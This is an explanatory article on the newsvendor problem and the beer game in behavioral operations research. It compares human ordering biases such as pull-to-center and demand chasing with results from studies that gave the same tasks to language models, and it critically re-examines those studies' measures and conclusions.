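# Do language model agents reproduce human biases in inventory and operations decisions?

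## What are the newsvendor problem and the beer game, and how do people go wrong in them?

Behavioral operations is the branch of management research that studies how people make stock and production decisions, and how far those decisions fall from the most profitable ones. Much of its laboratory work on ordering uses two exercises. In the newsvendor problem, one person chooses a single order quantity before knowing demand. In the beer game, four people run a small supply chain, each ordering from the next. People do badly at both, and their errors are consistent enough that a few numbers can summarize most of them. Since 2023 researchers have given the same exercises to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether they make the same errors. The answer depends on exactly what the human errors are, which is less settled than the textbook account suggests.

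### One order, unknown demand

A newspaper seller buys the day's copies in the morning. Any left at night are worthless, but if they run out, the seller loses sales. A fashion retailer that must order a whole season's stock in advance has the same problem, as does a manufacturer setting production capacity for a computer that will soon be obsolete.

To find the best order, suppose the seller has settled on q units and is wondering about one more. Each unit costs c, sells for p, and fetches a salvage value s if it is left over. Write F(q) for the probability that demand is q or less. The extra unit sells only if demand exceeds q, which happens with probability 1 − F(q), and then it earns p − c. Otherwise it stays on the shelf and loses c − s. So the extra unit is worth buying as long as

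(1 − F(q)) × (p − c) > F(q) × (c − s).

As q grows, the left side shrinks and the right side grows. The seller should stop where they meet, and rearranging gives the best order q*:

F(q*) = (p − c) / (p − s).

The ratio on the right, called the critical fractile, is the shortage cost (the profit missed on each unit short) divided by the sum of the shortage cost and the leftover cost. Expected profit is highest when the probability of meeting all demand equals this ratio. The seller should order more than median demand for a high-margin product, because its critical fractile is above one half, and less than median demand for a low-margin product, because its critical fractile is below one half.

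Most later work uses the numbers from *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000). Participants sold "wodgets" at 12 francs each, in an experimental currency, and unsold wodgets were worthless. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. In one condition a wodget cost 3 francs, so each sale earned 9 francs and each leftover lost 3. The critical fractile was therefore 9/12, or 0.75, and the best order was 0.75 × 300 = 225. In the other condition a wodget cost 9 francs, so the critical fractile was 3/12, or 0.25, and the best order was 75.

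Someone holding 150 cheap wodgets, the middle of the range, has an even chance of selling one more. The extra unit brings an expected gain of 4.5 francs against an expected loss of 1.5, so stopping at 150 gives up expected profit. At 225, the expected gain and loss from an extra unit are equal, at 2.25 francs each.

Thirty-four MBA students at Duke University took part, but a computer error spoiled one student's data. Each student placed 15 orders at each cost. The experimenters told them the demand distribution, and the software could show the spread of possible profits and the chance of selling out for any order they wanted to try. After every round, the students saw actual demand and their profit. They ordered 177 on average when the best order was 225, and 134 when it was 75.

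This is the pull-to-center effect, in which average orders lie between mean demand and the profit-maximising quantity. The students responded to cost by moving their orders in the right direction from the mean, but not far enough. They did this from the start. Among students who met each condition first, opening orders averaged 178 and 140, and these averages barely changed over fifteen rounds of feedback.

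### Measuring the errors

The anchor factor turns the shortfall into a single number. It is the share of the needed move from mean demand to the optimum that a decision maker fails to make, so that

q = mean + (1 − anchor factor) × (optimum − mean).

An anchor factor of 0 means ordering the optimal quantity, 1 means ordering the mean, and anything above 1 means adjusting from the mean in the wrong direction. A negative value means overshooting the optimum. For the high-margin product, the students should have ordered 75 more than the mean of 150, but they ordered about 27 more, or about 177. They made 36% of the adjustment, so their anchor factor was 0.64. For the low-margin product, they should have ordered 75 less than the mean but ordered about 16 less, which gives a factor of 0.79.

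These figures have held up well. Researchers at two universities reran the experiment in 2021 with nearly the original materials and the same approximate demand draws, and Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, report the pattern at both. The table compares their averages with those of Schweitzer and Cachon, who also ran a second experiment on students who had taken a two-hour class on the newsvendor problem. The anchor factors all use a mean of 150.

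| Sample | Average order (best: 225) | Anchor factor | Average order (best: 75) | Anchor factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon, first experiment (33 people) | 176.7 | 0.64 | 134.1 | 0.79 |
| Schweitzer and Cachon, previously taught (20 people) | 186.9 | 0.51 | 142.2 | 0.90 |
| Davis and Flicker, Cornell (40 people) | 196.3 | 0.38 | 131.3 | 0.75 |
| Davis and Flicker, UT Dallas (40 people) | 177.5 | 0.63 | 134.5 | 0.79 |

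The taught students had learned the optimal rule a year earlier, and it did not save them.

Schweitzer and Cachon calculate that someone placing the average order would give up 5% of the attainable expected profit on the high-margin product and 61% on the low-margin one. (The franc amounts they print are about a third lower than their own prices imply, but correcting them barely changes the percentages.) The profit curve is flat near the optimum, so a miss of 50 units does little harm when the margin is high, but a similar miss loses most of the profit when the margin is low. Two decision makers with the same anchor factor can therefore lose very different shares of their profit.

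Demand chasing is a separate error in which the decision maker moves the next order toward the last observed demand, although demand in each round is independent. Its score is the change in the order divided by the gap between last round's demand and last round's order. Someone who ordered 177 units, saw demand of 281 and then ordered 209 closed 32 units of a 104-unit gap, for a score of 0.31. This was also the average score for moves toward demand among the students who began with the high-margin product.

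In 64% of rounds, though, the students repeated their previous order. They moved toward the last demand in 25% and away from it in 11%, and they changed their orders less often as the rounds went by. Schweitzer and Cachon call this weak support for demand chasing, and it may be even weaker than they suggest. Someone who drew each order at random around 177, without looking at demand, would still appear to move toward it more than half the time, because after an unusually high order, both the next demand and the next order are likely to be lower. A count of moves toward demand is therefore weak evidence of chasing, whether the orders come from people or machines.

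### Why do people stop short?

Risk aversion could explain why people order too little of a high-margin product, but not why they order too much of a low-margin one. A cautious seller orders less, giving up some expected profit for a steadier income. Boulu-Reshef and Holt (2025), in *Inventory management with carryover in the laboratory*, prove that greater risk aversion lowers the best stock level even when unsold goods can be kept for the next period. This fits the high-margin case, where people order 177 and the order that maximizes expected profit is 225. But risk aversion should also push low-margin orders below the profit-maximizing 75, and people order 134.

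Other simple preferences fail for the same reason. Loss aversion and a dislike of waste lower both orders, while a fear of running out raises both. Schweitzer and Cachon concede that a mixture could work, with caution mattering more for one product and fear of stockouts mattering more for the other, but this explanation is not very satisfying because the balance has to change to suit the result.

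Explanations based on reference points do better. In prospect theory, the best known of these, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point, and they avoid risk among gains but seek it among losses. If losses are possible, this could make orders too low for one product and too high for the other. Schweitzer and Cachon therefore removed the possibility of a loss for 24 of the taught students by raising demand to between 901 and 1,200 units. Even the riskiest order (1,200 units at 9 francs each, followed by the lowest demand) then made a small profit. With current wealth as the reference point, prospect theory implies orders that are too low for both products here. But the students' orders were still pulled toward the center of the demand range, averaging 1,093 where 1,125 was best and 1,022 where 975 was best.

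Two explanations are consistent with all of these results. One is regret, with actual demand as the reference point. People may dislike having ordered too much or too little, and an order near the middle keeps the expected error small. The other is anchoring and insufficient adjustment, in which people start from an available number, here mean demand, and adjust too little. Anchoring is common in other settings. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, finds a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, although incentives seem to weaken it. But anchoring and regret imply the same orders in the newsvendor problem, so Schweitzer and Cachon's data cannot distinguish between them.

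Overconfidence can also produce this pattern, because someone who is too sure of the forecast treats demand as less spread out than it is. If a seller acts as though demand ran only from 75 to 225, the critical fractiles of 0.75 and 0.25 lead to orders of about 188 and 113, an anchor factor of one half in both cases. This explanation fits poorly with experiments that tell participants the distribution, since they would have to disbelieve what they had just read. Random error could also explain the pattern, because when the optimal order is near one end of the range, there is more room for mistakes toward the middle.

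Finally, demand chasing might cause the pull to the center. When the order is 75, demand exceeds it in three rounds out of four, so anyone who adjusts toward the last round's demand drifts upward. When the order is 225, they drift downward. Bostian, Holt and Smith (2008), in *Newsvendor "Pull-to-Center" Effect*, reproduced the effect and built a learning model on this idea that gives recent demand more weight than older demand. Demand chasing cannot fully explain the orders of Schweitzer and Cachon's students, whose first orders were already too close to 150, before they had any past demand to chase.

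A language model could produce averages of 177 and 134 for any of these reasons, or for a reason with no human counterpart, and we could not tell which from the averages alone.

### How firm is the human benchmark?

The direction of the effect is one of the best-established findings in this field. Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, combined 24 papers and found it very stable across studies. Earlier experiments that Davis and Flicker review found it in purchasing managers as well as students, even when participants played a hundred rounds. Boulu-Reshef and Holt report it when unsold stock carries over, so it does not depend on goods being perishable.

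Its size varies, so there is no single human anchor factor for a language model to match. In the table above, the anchor factor runs from 0.38 to 0.64 for the high-margin product and from 0.75 to 0.90 for the low-margin one, all on essentially the same task. Zhang and Siemsen conclude that the gap between the two conditions comes more from the design of the experiment than from a human tendency to adjust less for low-margin products. The gap varied a great deal from study to study, and it depended on how likely losses were, how the experimenters presented the cost of a shortage, and whether participants had a decision support tool.

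*Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (Lau, Hasija and Bearden, 2014) reexamined individual data from an earlier study and added a new experiment. The pull to the center appeared in the aggregate but described individuals poorly, because they differed widely. For example, a group in which some people order 225 and the rest order 130 can average 177 even though nobody orders 177. Schweitzer and Cachon's figures hint at similar variation. Among the taught students facing demand of 1 to 300, the average share of the needed move on the high-margin product was 0.49, but the median was 0.67. On the low-margin product the median was zero, so the typical student did not adjust at all. A language model whose average order equals the human average may therefore resemble no actual person, and asking one model the same question many times is not obviously comparable to asking many different people.

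Practice can also weaken the pull-to-center effect. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions*, Brokesova, Deck and Peliova let participants set an order level, watch demand play out every few seconds, and change the level at any time. Participants saw hundreds of outcomes in a short span, compared with a few dozen in older studies, according to *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* (Culverhouse College of Business). The effect shrank substantially and perhaps disappeared, and some of the learning carried over to the ordinary slow version. Repeated feedback on a given order level helped more than the freedom to try many levels.

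This makes sense because the feedback is noisy. The optimal order of 225 has a three in four chance of producing leftovers in any one round, so a good decision usually looks like over-ordering. People need to see profits from many rounds before they can tell that it isn't. The usual human benchmark, that people order too close to the mean, therefore describes beginners who have had little chance to learn.

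### Four stages and a delay

Rounds of the newsvendor problem are independent, but in the beer game a player's earlier orders affect later rounds. Jay Forrester developed the game at MIT in the late 1950s to teach management students about feedback and delay. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each player runs one stage of this chain and sees only the orders from the next stage down, and the players may not talk. They try to keep the team's total costs low, at $0.50 a week for every case in stock and $1.00 a week for every case they owe a customer.

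Every stage goes through the same steps each week:

1. The shipment due from the supplier arrives and goes into stock.
2. An order arrives from the customer.
3. The player ships what stock allows. Anything missing becomes a backlog, to fill later.
4. The player decides how much to order from the supplier. This is the only decision in the game.

An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier, and the beer takes two more to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. The factory waits three weeks for its own production. The supply line is the goods ordered but not yet received.

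In the standard game, customers want 4 cases a week until week 5, when demand jumps to 8 without warning and stays there. The retailer begins week 5 with 12 cases, receives 4 and sells 8, leaving 8. Even if the retailer reacts at once, only the 4-case orders placed earlier arrive before week 9, so stock falls to 4 in week 6 and 0 in week 7, and in week 8 the retailer owes 4 cases. If the retailer orders exactly 8 every week from week 5 on, deliveries match sales from week 9, but the backlog of 4 remains. To clear it, the retailer has to order more than 8 for a while.

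*Booms, Busts, and Beer* (Sterman, 2015) explains that after a lasting rise in demand, even a skilled manager must order more than they sell for a while to restore their stock, so their supplier faces a larger increase in demand than the original one. This pattern, in which orders vary more at each step away from the final customer, is called the bullwhip effect. But orders should soon settle, so repeated booms and busts happen only when managers make mistakes.

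The mistake appears in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), the working-paper version of the 1989 article that made the game famous in research. Sterman analysed eleven games with 44 players, including students and executives. Teams' costs were about ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customer demand rose from 4 to 8, but factory orders peaked at 32 on average, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailers' orders. Stocks swung between large backlogs and surpluses in cycles of about 21 weeks. If anything, these were the better players, because Sterman discarded most of the 48 recorded games for bookkeeping errors, and the most unstable games tended to have the most errors.

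To find out what the players were doing, Sterman fitted a rule to each one's orders:

order = expected demand + a × (target − stock − b × supply line),

with orders never below zero. Here a is the fraction of any shortfall that the player orders each week, and b is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. The best value of b is 1, because a case on its way is as good as a case in hand for deciding whether to order another. The average was 0.34. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of what they had already ordered. Sterman compares this to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because the first has not arrived and the diner is still hungry.

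One factory manager had a = 0.65 and b = 0. With a three-week production delay, a shortage of 20 cases would lead this player to order 13 cases a week for three weeks, 39 in all, before the first delivery arrived. The player's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the stock later reached 69. Another factory manager counted the supply line in full and damped the swings, even though the distributor's orders were more erratic. Few players recognised their own part in the swings. When Sterman asked them afterwards to sketch customer demand, most drew a large wave that peaked between 12 and 40 cases, and blamed the customers for it.

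Players in the standard beer game do not know what demand will be, so they have some reason to order extra when it jumps without explanation. A bullwhip can also be rational when firms order in batches, when price changes make it worthwhile to buy early, or when a supplier rations scarce goods and customers inflate their orders to get a bigger share. The experiment in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) removed all four reasons. It had no fixed ordering costs, price changes or rival customers. Demand was uniform between 0 and 8 cases and independent from week to week, and the experimenters explained this to every player and left it written on the board throughout.

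Under those conditions the best plan is a base-stock policy, a rule that orders enough to bring stock on hand plus supply line up to a fixed target. Once stock has settled, a player following it just passes on each order received, so the variance of orders cannot grow. But across eleven teams of undergraduates, orders became more variable at 82% of the links between stages. Multiplying the increases at the three links gives factory orders about 5.4 times as variable as retail orders. Sterman found almost exactly the same increase with unknown demand, so telling people everything about demand seems to have helped very little.

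Players again amplify orders partly because they underweight the supply line, the stock they have ordered but not yet received. An extra case in stock or on order should cut the next order by one case. Croson and Donohue estimate that players cut it by an average of 0.24 cases for each extra case in stock and only 0.03 for each extra case on order. All 44 players gave the supply line less weight than stock on hand. An informal session with 20 logistics managers, many of whom already knew the game, showed a weaker form of the pattern, with amplification at 75% of links.

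In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue showed every player the stock levels of all four stages. The bullwhip weakened, appearing in 69% of links, but 42 of 44 players still underweighted the supply line. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes an attempt to replicate the benefit of sharing stock information with 484 students at two universities. Orders varied less with the information at both universities, but the difference was statistically significant at only one. Some players were also orders of magnitude more erratic than anyone in the original study. At UT Dallas, the average variance of orders without shared information was 8,434, while the median was 20. A few such players can distort a comparison between a language model and "the average human" in the beer game, so medians are safer to use.

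## Do language models order too close to average demand?

When researchers gave GPT-4 Schweitzer and Cachon's newsvendor problem, it ordered an average of 182 units of the high-margin product, close to the 177 that students ordered in the original study. The best order was 225. For the low-margin product, where the best order was 75, the students averaged 134 and GPT-4 averaged 175. The students' average fell between the best order and mean demand, as the pull-to-center effect predicts, but GPT-4 ordered more than mean demand and so did not show the effect for this product.

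### The wodget experiment, with models as the students

The GPT-4 figures come from *Large Language Newsvendor*, in which Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) kept the original prices, the demand range and even the word "wodgets". They tested three models: OpenAI's GPT-4 from 2023, its faster and cheaper successor GPT-4o from 2024, and LLaMA-8B, a small open model from Meta that they ran on their own machine.

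Each run lasted 15 rounds. The prompt contained the rules, the demand distribution, and instructions to maximize profit and explain the reasoning behind each order. From round 2 on, it also included the last order, the demand that followed, the profit, and the running total. Liu and colleagues repeated each condition ten times with different demand draws and varied which product came first. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, to 1.0, so the same prompt could produce different orders.

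In their Experiment 1, the prompt did not contain the formula for the best order. These are the average orders, with anchor factors again calculated from a mean of 150.

| Who ordered | Cost 3 (best: 225) | Anchor factor | Cost 9 (best: 75) | Anchor factor | Gap between the two orders (best: 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schweitzer and Cachon's students | 176.8 | 0.64 | 134.1 | 0.79 | 42.8 |
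| GPT-4 | 182.4 | 0.57 | 175.3 | 1.34 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 176.0 | 0.65 | 168.9 | 1.25 | 7.1 |
| LLaMA-8B | 147.7 | 1.03 | 158.5 | 1.11 | −10.7 |

Liu and colleagues' paper has a misprint in the formula for its measure of anchoring, the "mean adjustment score". For the high-margin product, the printed formula is (best order − mean) / (order − mean), which comes to about 2.3 for GPT-4. The reported scores are 0.41 and 0.45, depending on which product came first. These match the inverse, (order − mean) / (best order − mean), and of the two versions only the inverse fits the paper's description, in which 1 is full adjustment and 0 is none. The reported score is therefore one minus the anchor factor. The formula for profit efficiency is also inverted, with the best possible profit in the numerator.

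### Stopping short, or ignoring the cost?

Liu and colleagues conclude that all three models reproduce the human "Too Low/Too High" pattern and sometimes amplify it. They base their figure of 70% amplification on the low-margin product, which GPT-4 over-ordered by 100 units and the students by 59. They calculated the figure correctly, but their interpretation of it is doubtful.

A machine that always ordered 179 units, whatever the product cost, would order too little when the best order is 225 and too much when it is 75. So would a machine with any other fixed order between 75 and 225. This behavior would count as the pull-to-center effect under a looser definition, such as the one in the abstract of *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect*, where orders are "too low when they should be high and vice versa". The stricter definition, that average orders lie between mean demand and the optimum,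 excludes it.

GPT-4 barely changed its order when the cost rose. When the cost tripled from 3 to 9 francs, its average order fell by 7 units but should have fallen by 150. That is about 5% of the needed change, compared with 29% for the students. GPT-4o also made 5% of the needed change. LLaMA-8B ordered more of the product with the lower margin than of the one with the higher margin.

The anchor factor mixes how strongly orders respond to cost with how high they are overall, which the midpoint of the two orders measures. The students' midpoint was 155, close to mean demand, but their orders responded too weakly to cost. GPT-4's midpoint was 179 and GPT-4o's was 172. These models' orders showed almost no response to cost and were generally above the mean. Ordering high makes the models look better on the high-margin product, where the best order is above the mean. GPT-4's human-like anchor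 factor of 0.57 on that product is mostly a result of ordering about 180 units whatever the product.

Of the three models, LLaMA-8B came closest to ordering the mean demand of 150. Its midpoint was 153, and both of its averages were within 9 units of the mean.

Feedback did not correct the models either. Liu and colleagues fitted a line to the size of the error over the 15 rounds. With uniform demand, GPT-4's error grew by about 0.4 units a round on the high-margin product and 0.8 on the low-margin one. GPT-4o's error also grew a little. LLaMA-8B's error shrank by 0.4 units a round on the low-margin product, but at that rate it would need well over a hundred rounds to reach the optimum. The students' averages had also barely moved in 15 rounds, although their low-margin orders were better to begin with.

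The models' written explanations are at best suggestive of what went wrong, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its order. The models often emphasized the risk of leftover stock when the margin was high and the risk of lost sales when it was low, although maximizing profit calls for the opposite emphasis. The dominant word in the explanations was "balance". In some, the model gave the correct optimal quantity and then moved away from it. After one round of high demand, GPT-4o ordered 230 units of the low-margin product and wrote that it did so to "balance profit maximization with inventory risk minimization".

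One of GPT-4's explanations also suggests a miscalculation. In a run where the prompt supplied the formula, GPT-4 wrote that the formula gave 225 units and that it would order 210 to reduce the risk of a surplus. Liu and colleagues call this overthinking, in which a rule of thumb overrides a sound calculation. But they place the remark in the low-margin condition, where the formula gives 75. Unless they attached it to the wrong product, GPT-4 used the other product's critical fractile and then made a sensible-sounding adjustment to the wrong answer. A few such errors would pull the average low-margin order far above mean demand, even without anchoring.

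This also weakens Liu and colleagues' "paradox of intelligence", the claim that the more sophisticated GPT-4 is less rational than the streamlined GPT-4o. In Experiment 1, the two models order almost the same amounts when demand is uniform. GPT-4 orders 43 units too few of the high-margin product and GPT-4o orders 49 too few, while for the low-margin product they order 100 and 94 units too many. GPT-4o's near-optimal orders come from the runs that supplied the formula. The evidence for the paradox therefore concerns how well the models follow a rule they are given, and it depends on treating the older model as the more intelligent one.

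### What the orders would earn

The distinction between a weak response and no response matters a good deal for profit. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat demand as continuous from 0 to 300. Someone who orders q units sells q − q²/600 of them on average. At a price of 12 francs, expected revenue is therefore 12q − 0.02q², and subtracting the cost of the order gives

expected profit at cost 3 = 9q − 0.02q²

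expected profit at cost 9 = 3q − 0.02q².

Expected profit on the low-margin product is zero at q = 0, peaks at q = 75, and returns to zero at q = 150, which is mean demand. A seller who orders more than the mean therefore loses money on average. The pull-to-center effect, however strong, would keep average orders below 150, where expected profit is positive, but all three models ordered more than 150 on average.

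| Average orders of | Profit at cost 3 | Profit at cost 9 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal seller | 1,012.5 | 112.5 | 1,125.0 |
| Schweitzer and Cachon's students | 966.1 | 42.7 | 1,008.8 |
| A seller who always orders 150 | 900.0 | 0.0 | 900.0 |
| GPT-4o | 964.5 | −63.8 | 900.7 |
| GPT-4 | 976.2 | −88.5 | 887.7 |
| LLaMA-8B | 893.1 | −26.8 | 866.3 |

On the high-margin product, GPT-4 earns 96% of the best possible profit, slightly more than the students. A firm that tested it only on such products would see no problem. On the low-margin product, GPT-4 loses 88.5 francs a round when it could have made a profit of 112.5. Across both products, it does slightly worse than a seller who ignores cost and always orders 150, while GPT-4o does about as well as that seller.

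These figures somewhat overstate how well everyone in the table did, because they assume that each seller places the average order every round. The profit curve bends downward, so variation around the average reduces expected profit by 0.02 francs times the variance of the orders, if the orders don't depend on the demand to come. A standard deviation of 50 units would take away another 50 francs a round. GPT-4o's single order of 230 low-margin wodgets had an expected loss of 368 francs.

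### When demand clusters around the middle

Uniform demand is unusual, and Liu and colleagues also tried a normal and a lognormal distribution over roughly the same range. In the normal distribution, demand clusters around 150 and very high or low values are rare. In the lognormal distribution, most values are moderate, with a long tail of high ones. Clustering brings the best orders closer together, because a smaller move away from the middle changes the chance of selling out by the same amount.

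| Demand | Product | Best order | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | LLaMA-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | High-margin | 184 | 181.1 | 169.6 | 154.4 |
| Normal | Low-margin | 117 | 175.6 | 157.9 | 153.6 |
| Lognormal | High-margin | 165 | 168.1 | 165.6 | 144.9 |
| Lognormal | Low-margin | 135 | 163.5 | 138.9 | 146.6 |

With lognormal demand, the high-margin error nearly disappears for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which order 3 units and 1 unit too many. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the bias depends on the skewness of demand, but a simpler explanation is enough for GPT-4. Across the three kinds of demand, its high-margin orders were 182, 181 and 168, while the best order fell from 225 to 165. Its low-margin orders were 175, 176 and 164, so they went down overall while the best order rose from 75 to 135. GPT-4 seems to have ordered roughly the same amount of both products under each distribution,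 a bit above the mean, and the best high-margin order happened to fall close to that amount. This had already happened with normal demand, where GPT-4 ordered only 3 units too few.

GPT-4o looks better with lognormal demand. Its two orders are 27 units apart, and the best gap was 30. That would be a nearly complete response to cost, but it would be a mistake to rely on this result.

The adjustment scores in the same paper imply that GPT-4o ordered about 139 low-margin units when the high-margin product came first and about 158 when the low-margin product came first. These average roughly 149, but the printed average is 138.9, which matches only the high-margin-first figure.

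The low-margin error also costs less when demand clusters around its average. With normally distributed demand, GPT-4's average order of 176 would earn about 108 francs a round, out of a possible 262. The model would no longer lose money, but it would still earn only about 41% of the attainable profit. The students' average low-margin order earned a similar share, 38%, with uniform demand.

### Tests with only one product

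A second newsvendor test, in *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025), covers more models but a smaller part of the problem. *AIM-Bench* is a set of inventory tasks for language model agents, and the newsvendor problem is the simplest of them. An earlier paper, *Can AI Solve Newsvendor Problem Without Making Biased Decisions?* (Su, Lang and Chen, posted in September 2023), had given the classic problem to GPT-4. To make the test closer to an agent at work, Zhao and colleagues gave each model a memory of its earlier observations and orders and had it play 20 rounds.

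The models also received the problem in two wordings. The goal was either to maximize expected profit or to minimize the shortfall from what a seller with perfect foresight would earn, which is the same problem described as a loss. If the models behaved as prospect theory describes, the loss wording should have made them take more risk and so order more.

The published anchoring results are for a high-margin product with a unit cost of $3. The last column of this table converts them to the wodget scale so they are easier to compare with the orders above.

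| Model | Anchor factor | Equivalent wodget order (best: 225) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | about 0 | 225 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.405 | 195 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.70 (profit wording), 0.74 (loss wording) | 173, 170 |
| GPT-4o | 1 and 0.925 in the two wordings | 150, 156 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.375 | 122 |

The wording made little difference to GPT-4o or Qwen, and Zhao and colleagues found no sign that describing the problem as a loss reversed the models' attitude to risk. Differences between models were much larger. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had an anchor factor close to the 0.38 measured for Cornell students in Davis and Flicker's replication. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, showed no anchoring.

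Zhao and colleagues describe most of these results as anchoring on mean demand, and suggest that the models match statistical patterns in text instead of reasoning to an answer. They did not test that explanation. Anchoring is the wrong label for DeepSeek-V3's result, since a factor of 1.375 means that the model ordered less than mean demand for a product whose optimal order was above the mean. A seller who anchors on the mean and adjusts too little would order between the mean and the optimum. Strong caution about leftover stock could produce an order below the mean, as could a mistake in the critical fractile.

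We can't tell from a single product whether a model responds to cost. The machine that always prints 179 would score about 0.61 here, better than Qwen and close to many human samples. If DeepSeek-V3 orders too little of everything, it would do rather well on a low-margin product, but if it adjusts in the wrong direction, it would do terribly. Even Gemini's perfect score is incomplete evidence, although a correct calculation is a more likely explanation than a fixed habit that happens to land exactly on the optimum.

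### The same model, three different answers

GPT-4o did well in a third newsvendor test, reported in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha, 2025). The researchers set up 40 agents for each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and gave every agent the age, gender, race and academic background of a real person. The agents played 30 rounds with demand uniform between 0 and 300. With no hints about risk and no human examples to copy, all three models' orders clustered tightly near the optimum, while the human orders were widely scattered.

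The unit cost and price changed from round to round in this test, and the optimal order changed with them, so a model that always ordered the same quantity could not have stayed close to the optimum. If the result is right, it directly contradicts Liu and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o adjusted its orders by only 5% of the amount needed. However, the newsvendor test was a supplement to a study of auctions, and Feng and colleagues present its results in charts and general descriptions. Without a table of average orders at each margin, it is hard to tell how close the orders were to the optimum.

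On a high-margin product, GPT-4o has an anchor factor of 0.65 in one study and about 1 in another, and in a third it orders close to the best quantity. Randomness in the model's answers is unlikely to explain why these results differ. Feng and colleagues ran every configuration three times and found correlations above 0.99 between runs, and changing the temperature had little effect.

The instructions are a more plausible explanation. Feng and colleagues gave their agents worked examples of the profit calculation, which may have prompted the models to calculate. They also changed the price and cost every round, which draws attention to the margin. Liu and colleagues held the margin fixed for 15 rounds and reported a new demand figure each time, so only demand seemed to change. Their prompt also told the model to consider the costs of ordering too much and too little, which is reasonable advice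 but may have encouraged it to write about balance. None of the three studies changed these features one at a time, so this remains a guess. Still, an anchor factor applies to a model together with its prompt, so "GPT-4o anchors on the mean" is too strong a statement.

### What about newer models?

No published newsvendor test seems to cover the models released in 2026. Researchers have moved on to harder problems. For example, *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and two other recent models on managing a four-stage supply chain, where each order affects later rounds and no single anchor factor applies.

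Current models certainly have the technical knowledge. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol wrote its own rule for a harder inventory problem, in which stock carries over, deliveries take time and the seller loses any sale it cannot fill. The rule is

order = the smaller of the order limit and (target − predicted stock − γ × uncertainty),

with orders never below zero. Predicted stock is what the seller should still have just before the new order arrives, and γ sets how much the rule allows for uncertainty in that prediction. With γ at zero, it becomes a policy that operations researchers already knew. GPT-4 in 2023 could not reliably move its order in the right direction when the cost of a wodget tripled.

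A newer model can still be weak at choosing order quantities directly, though, which is a different task from writing a good ordering rule. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on placing orders directly in a problem where stock carries over. As the critical fractile increased from 0.50 to 0.95, the share of periods in which the model had stock left over rose only from 74% to 76%, compared with a rise from 47% to 60% under a standard ordering rule.

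## Do they chase recent demand or carry old habits into new conditions?

In the newsvendor problem, a seller who knows the demand distribution has no reason to change an order because of what just sold. Liu and colleagues report that language models make such changes far more than people do, while Zhao and colleagues report that they make them less. Both teams tested GPT-4o, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement.

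### Two studies, opposite answers

Liu and colleagues checked whether each change in the order moved it toward the previous round's demand. They sorted rounds by the gap between order and demand, and compared the models with Schweitzer and Cachon's students. The table covers the quarter of rounds with the largest gaps, under uniform demand. In each cell, the first figure is for those who began with the low-margin product and the second is for those who began with the high-margin one.

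| Who ordered | Order unchanged | Moved toward demand | Toward, as a share of all changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 72%, 59% | 17%, 38% | 58%, 91% |
| GPT-4 | 7%, 0% | 86%, 93% | 92%, 93% |
| GPT-4o | 0%, 8% | 100%, 83% | 100%, 91% |
| LLaMA-8B | 0%, 8% | 69%, 75% | 69%, 82% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models amplify human demand chasing, but the last column suggests that much of the difference arises because the models almost never repeat an order. When students who began with the high-margin product changed an order after a large miss, they moved toward demand 91% of the time, as GPT-4o did.

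Liu and colleagues also write that large errors should rationally prompt a correction toward demand. That would be true for a seller still learning the demand distribution, but here the prompt gives the distribution, so the order should stay the same after an error of any size.

Some of the moves toward demand are also an artefact. Lau and Bearden (2013), in *Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited*, found that the usual measures often showed chasing even when simulated orders were independent of past demand. The artefact is larger after large misses, because they tend to involve unusually high or low orders. A seller who drew orders at random around 150, with a standard deviation of 20 to 30 units, would move toward demand after roughly 65% to 70% of the largest misses. LLaMA-8B's 69% and 75% are close to that range, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o are well above it.

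Zhao and colleagues instead used the correlation between each order and the previous round's demand, the measure Lau and Bearden recommend. A positive correlation indicates chasing, and zero indicates none. They report that the models were significantly less biased than people but don't give the correlations. Researchers disagree about which measure to use. A reply, *Comment on "Newsvendor Demand Chasing Revisited"* (2020), attributes the false positives to autocorrelation, meaning that each order resembles the one before. It recommends a regression based on partial adjustment, which estimates how much of the gap between order and demand a seller closes.

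### How both results could be right

Suppose a seller orders 150 units and closes 2% of the gap every round. If demand is 250, the next order is 152. If demand is then 52, the order goes back to 150. Every move is toward demand, so this seller scores 100% on direction. But each order is mostly the accumulated result of older rounds, and the latest demand has little influence on it. For a seller who closes a share b of the gap each round, the long-run correlation is

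correlation = √(b × (2 − b)).

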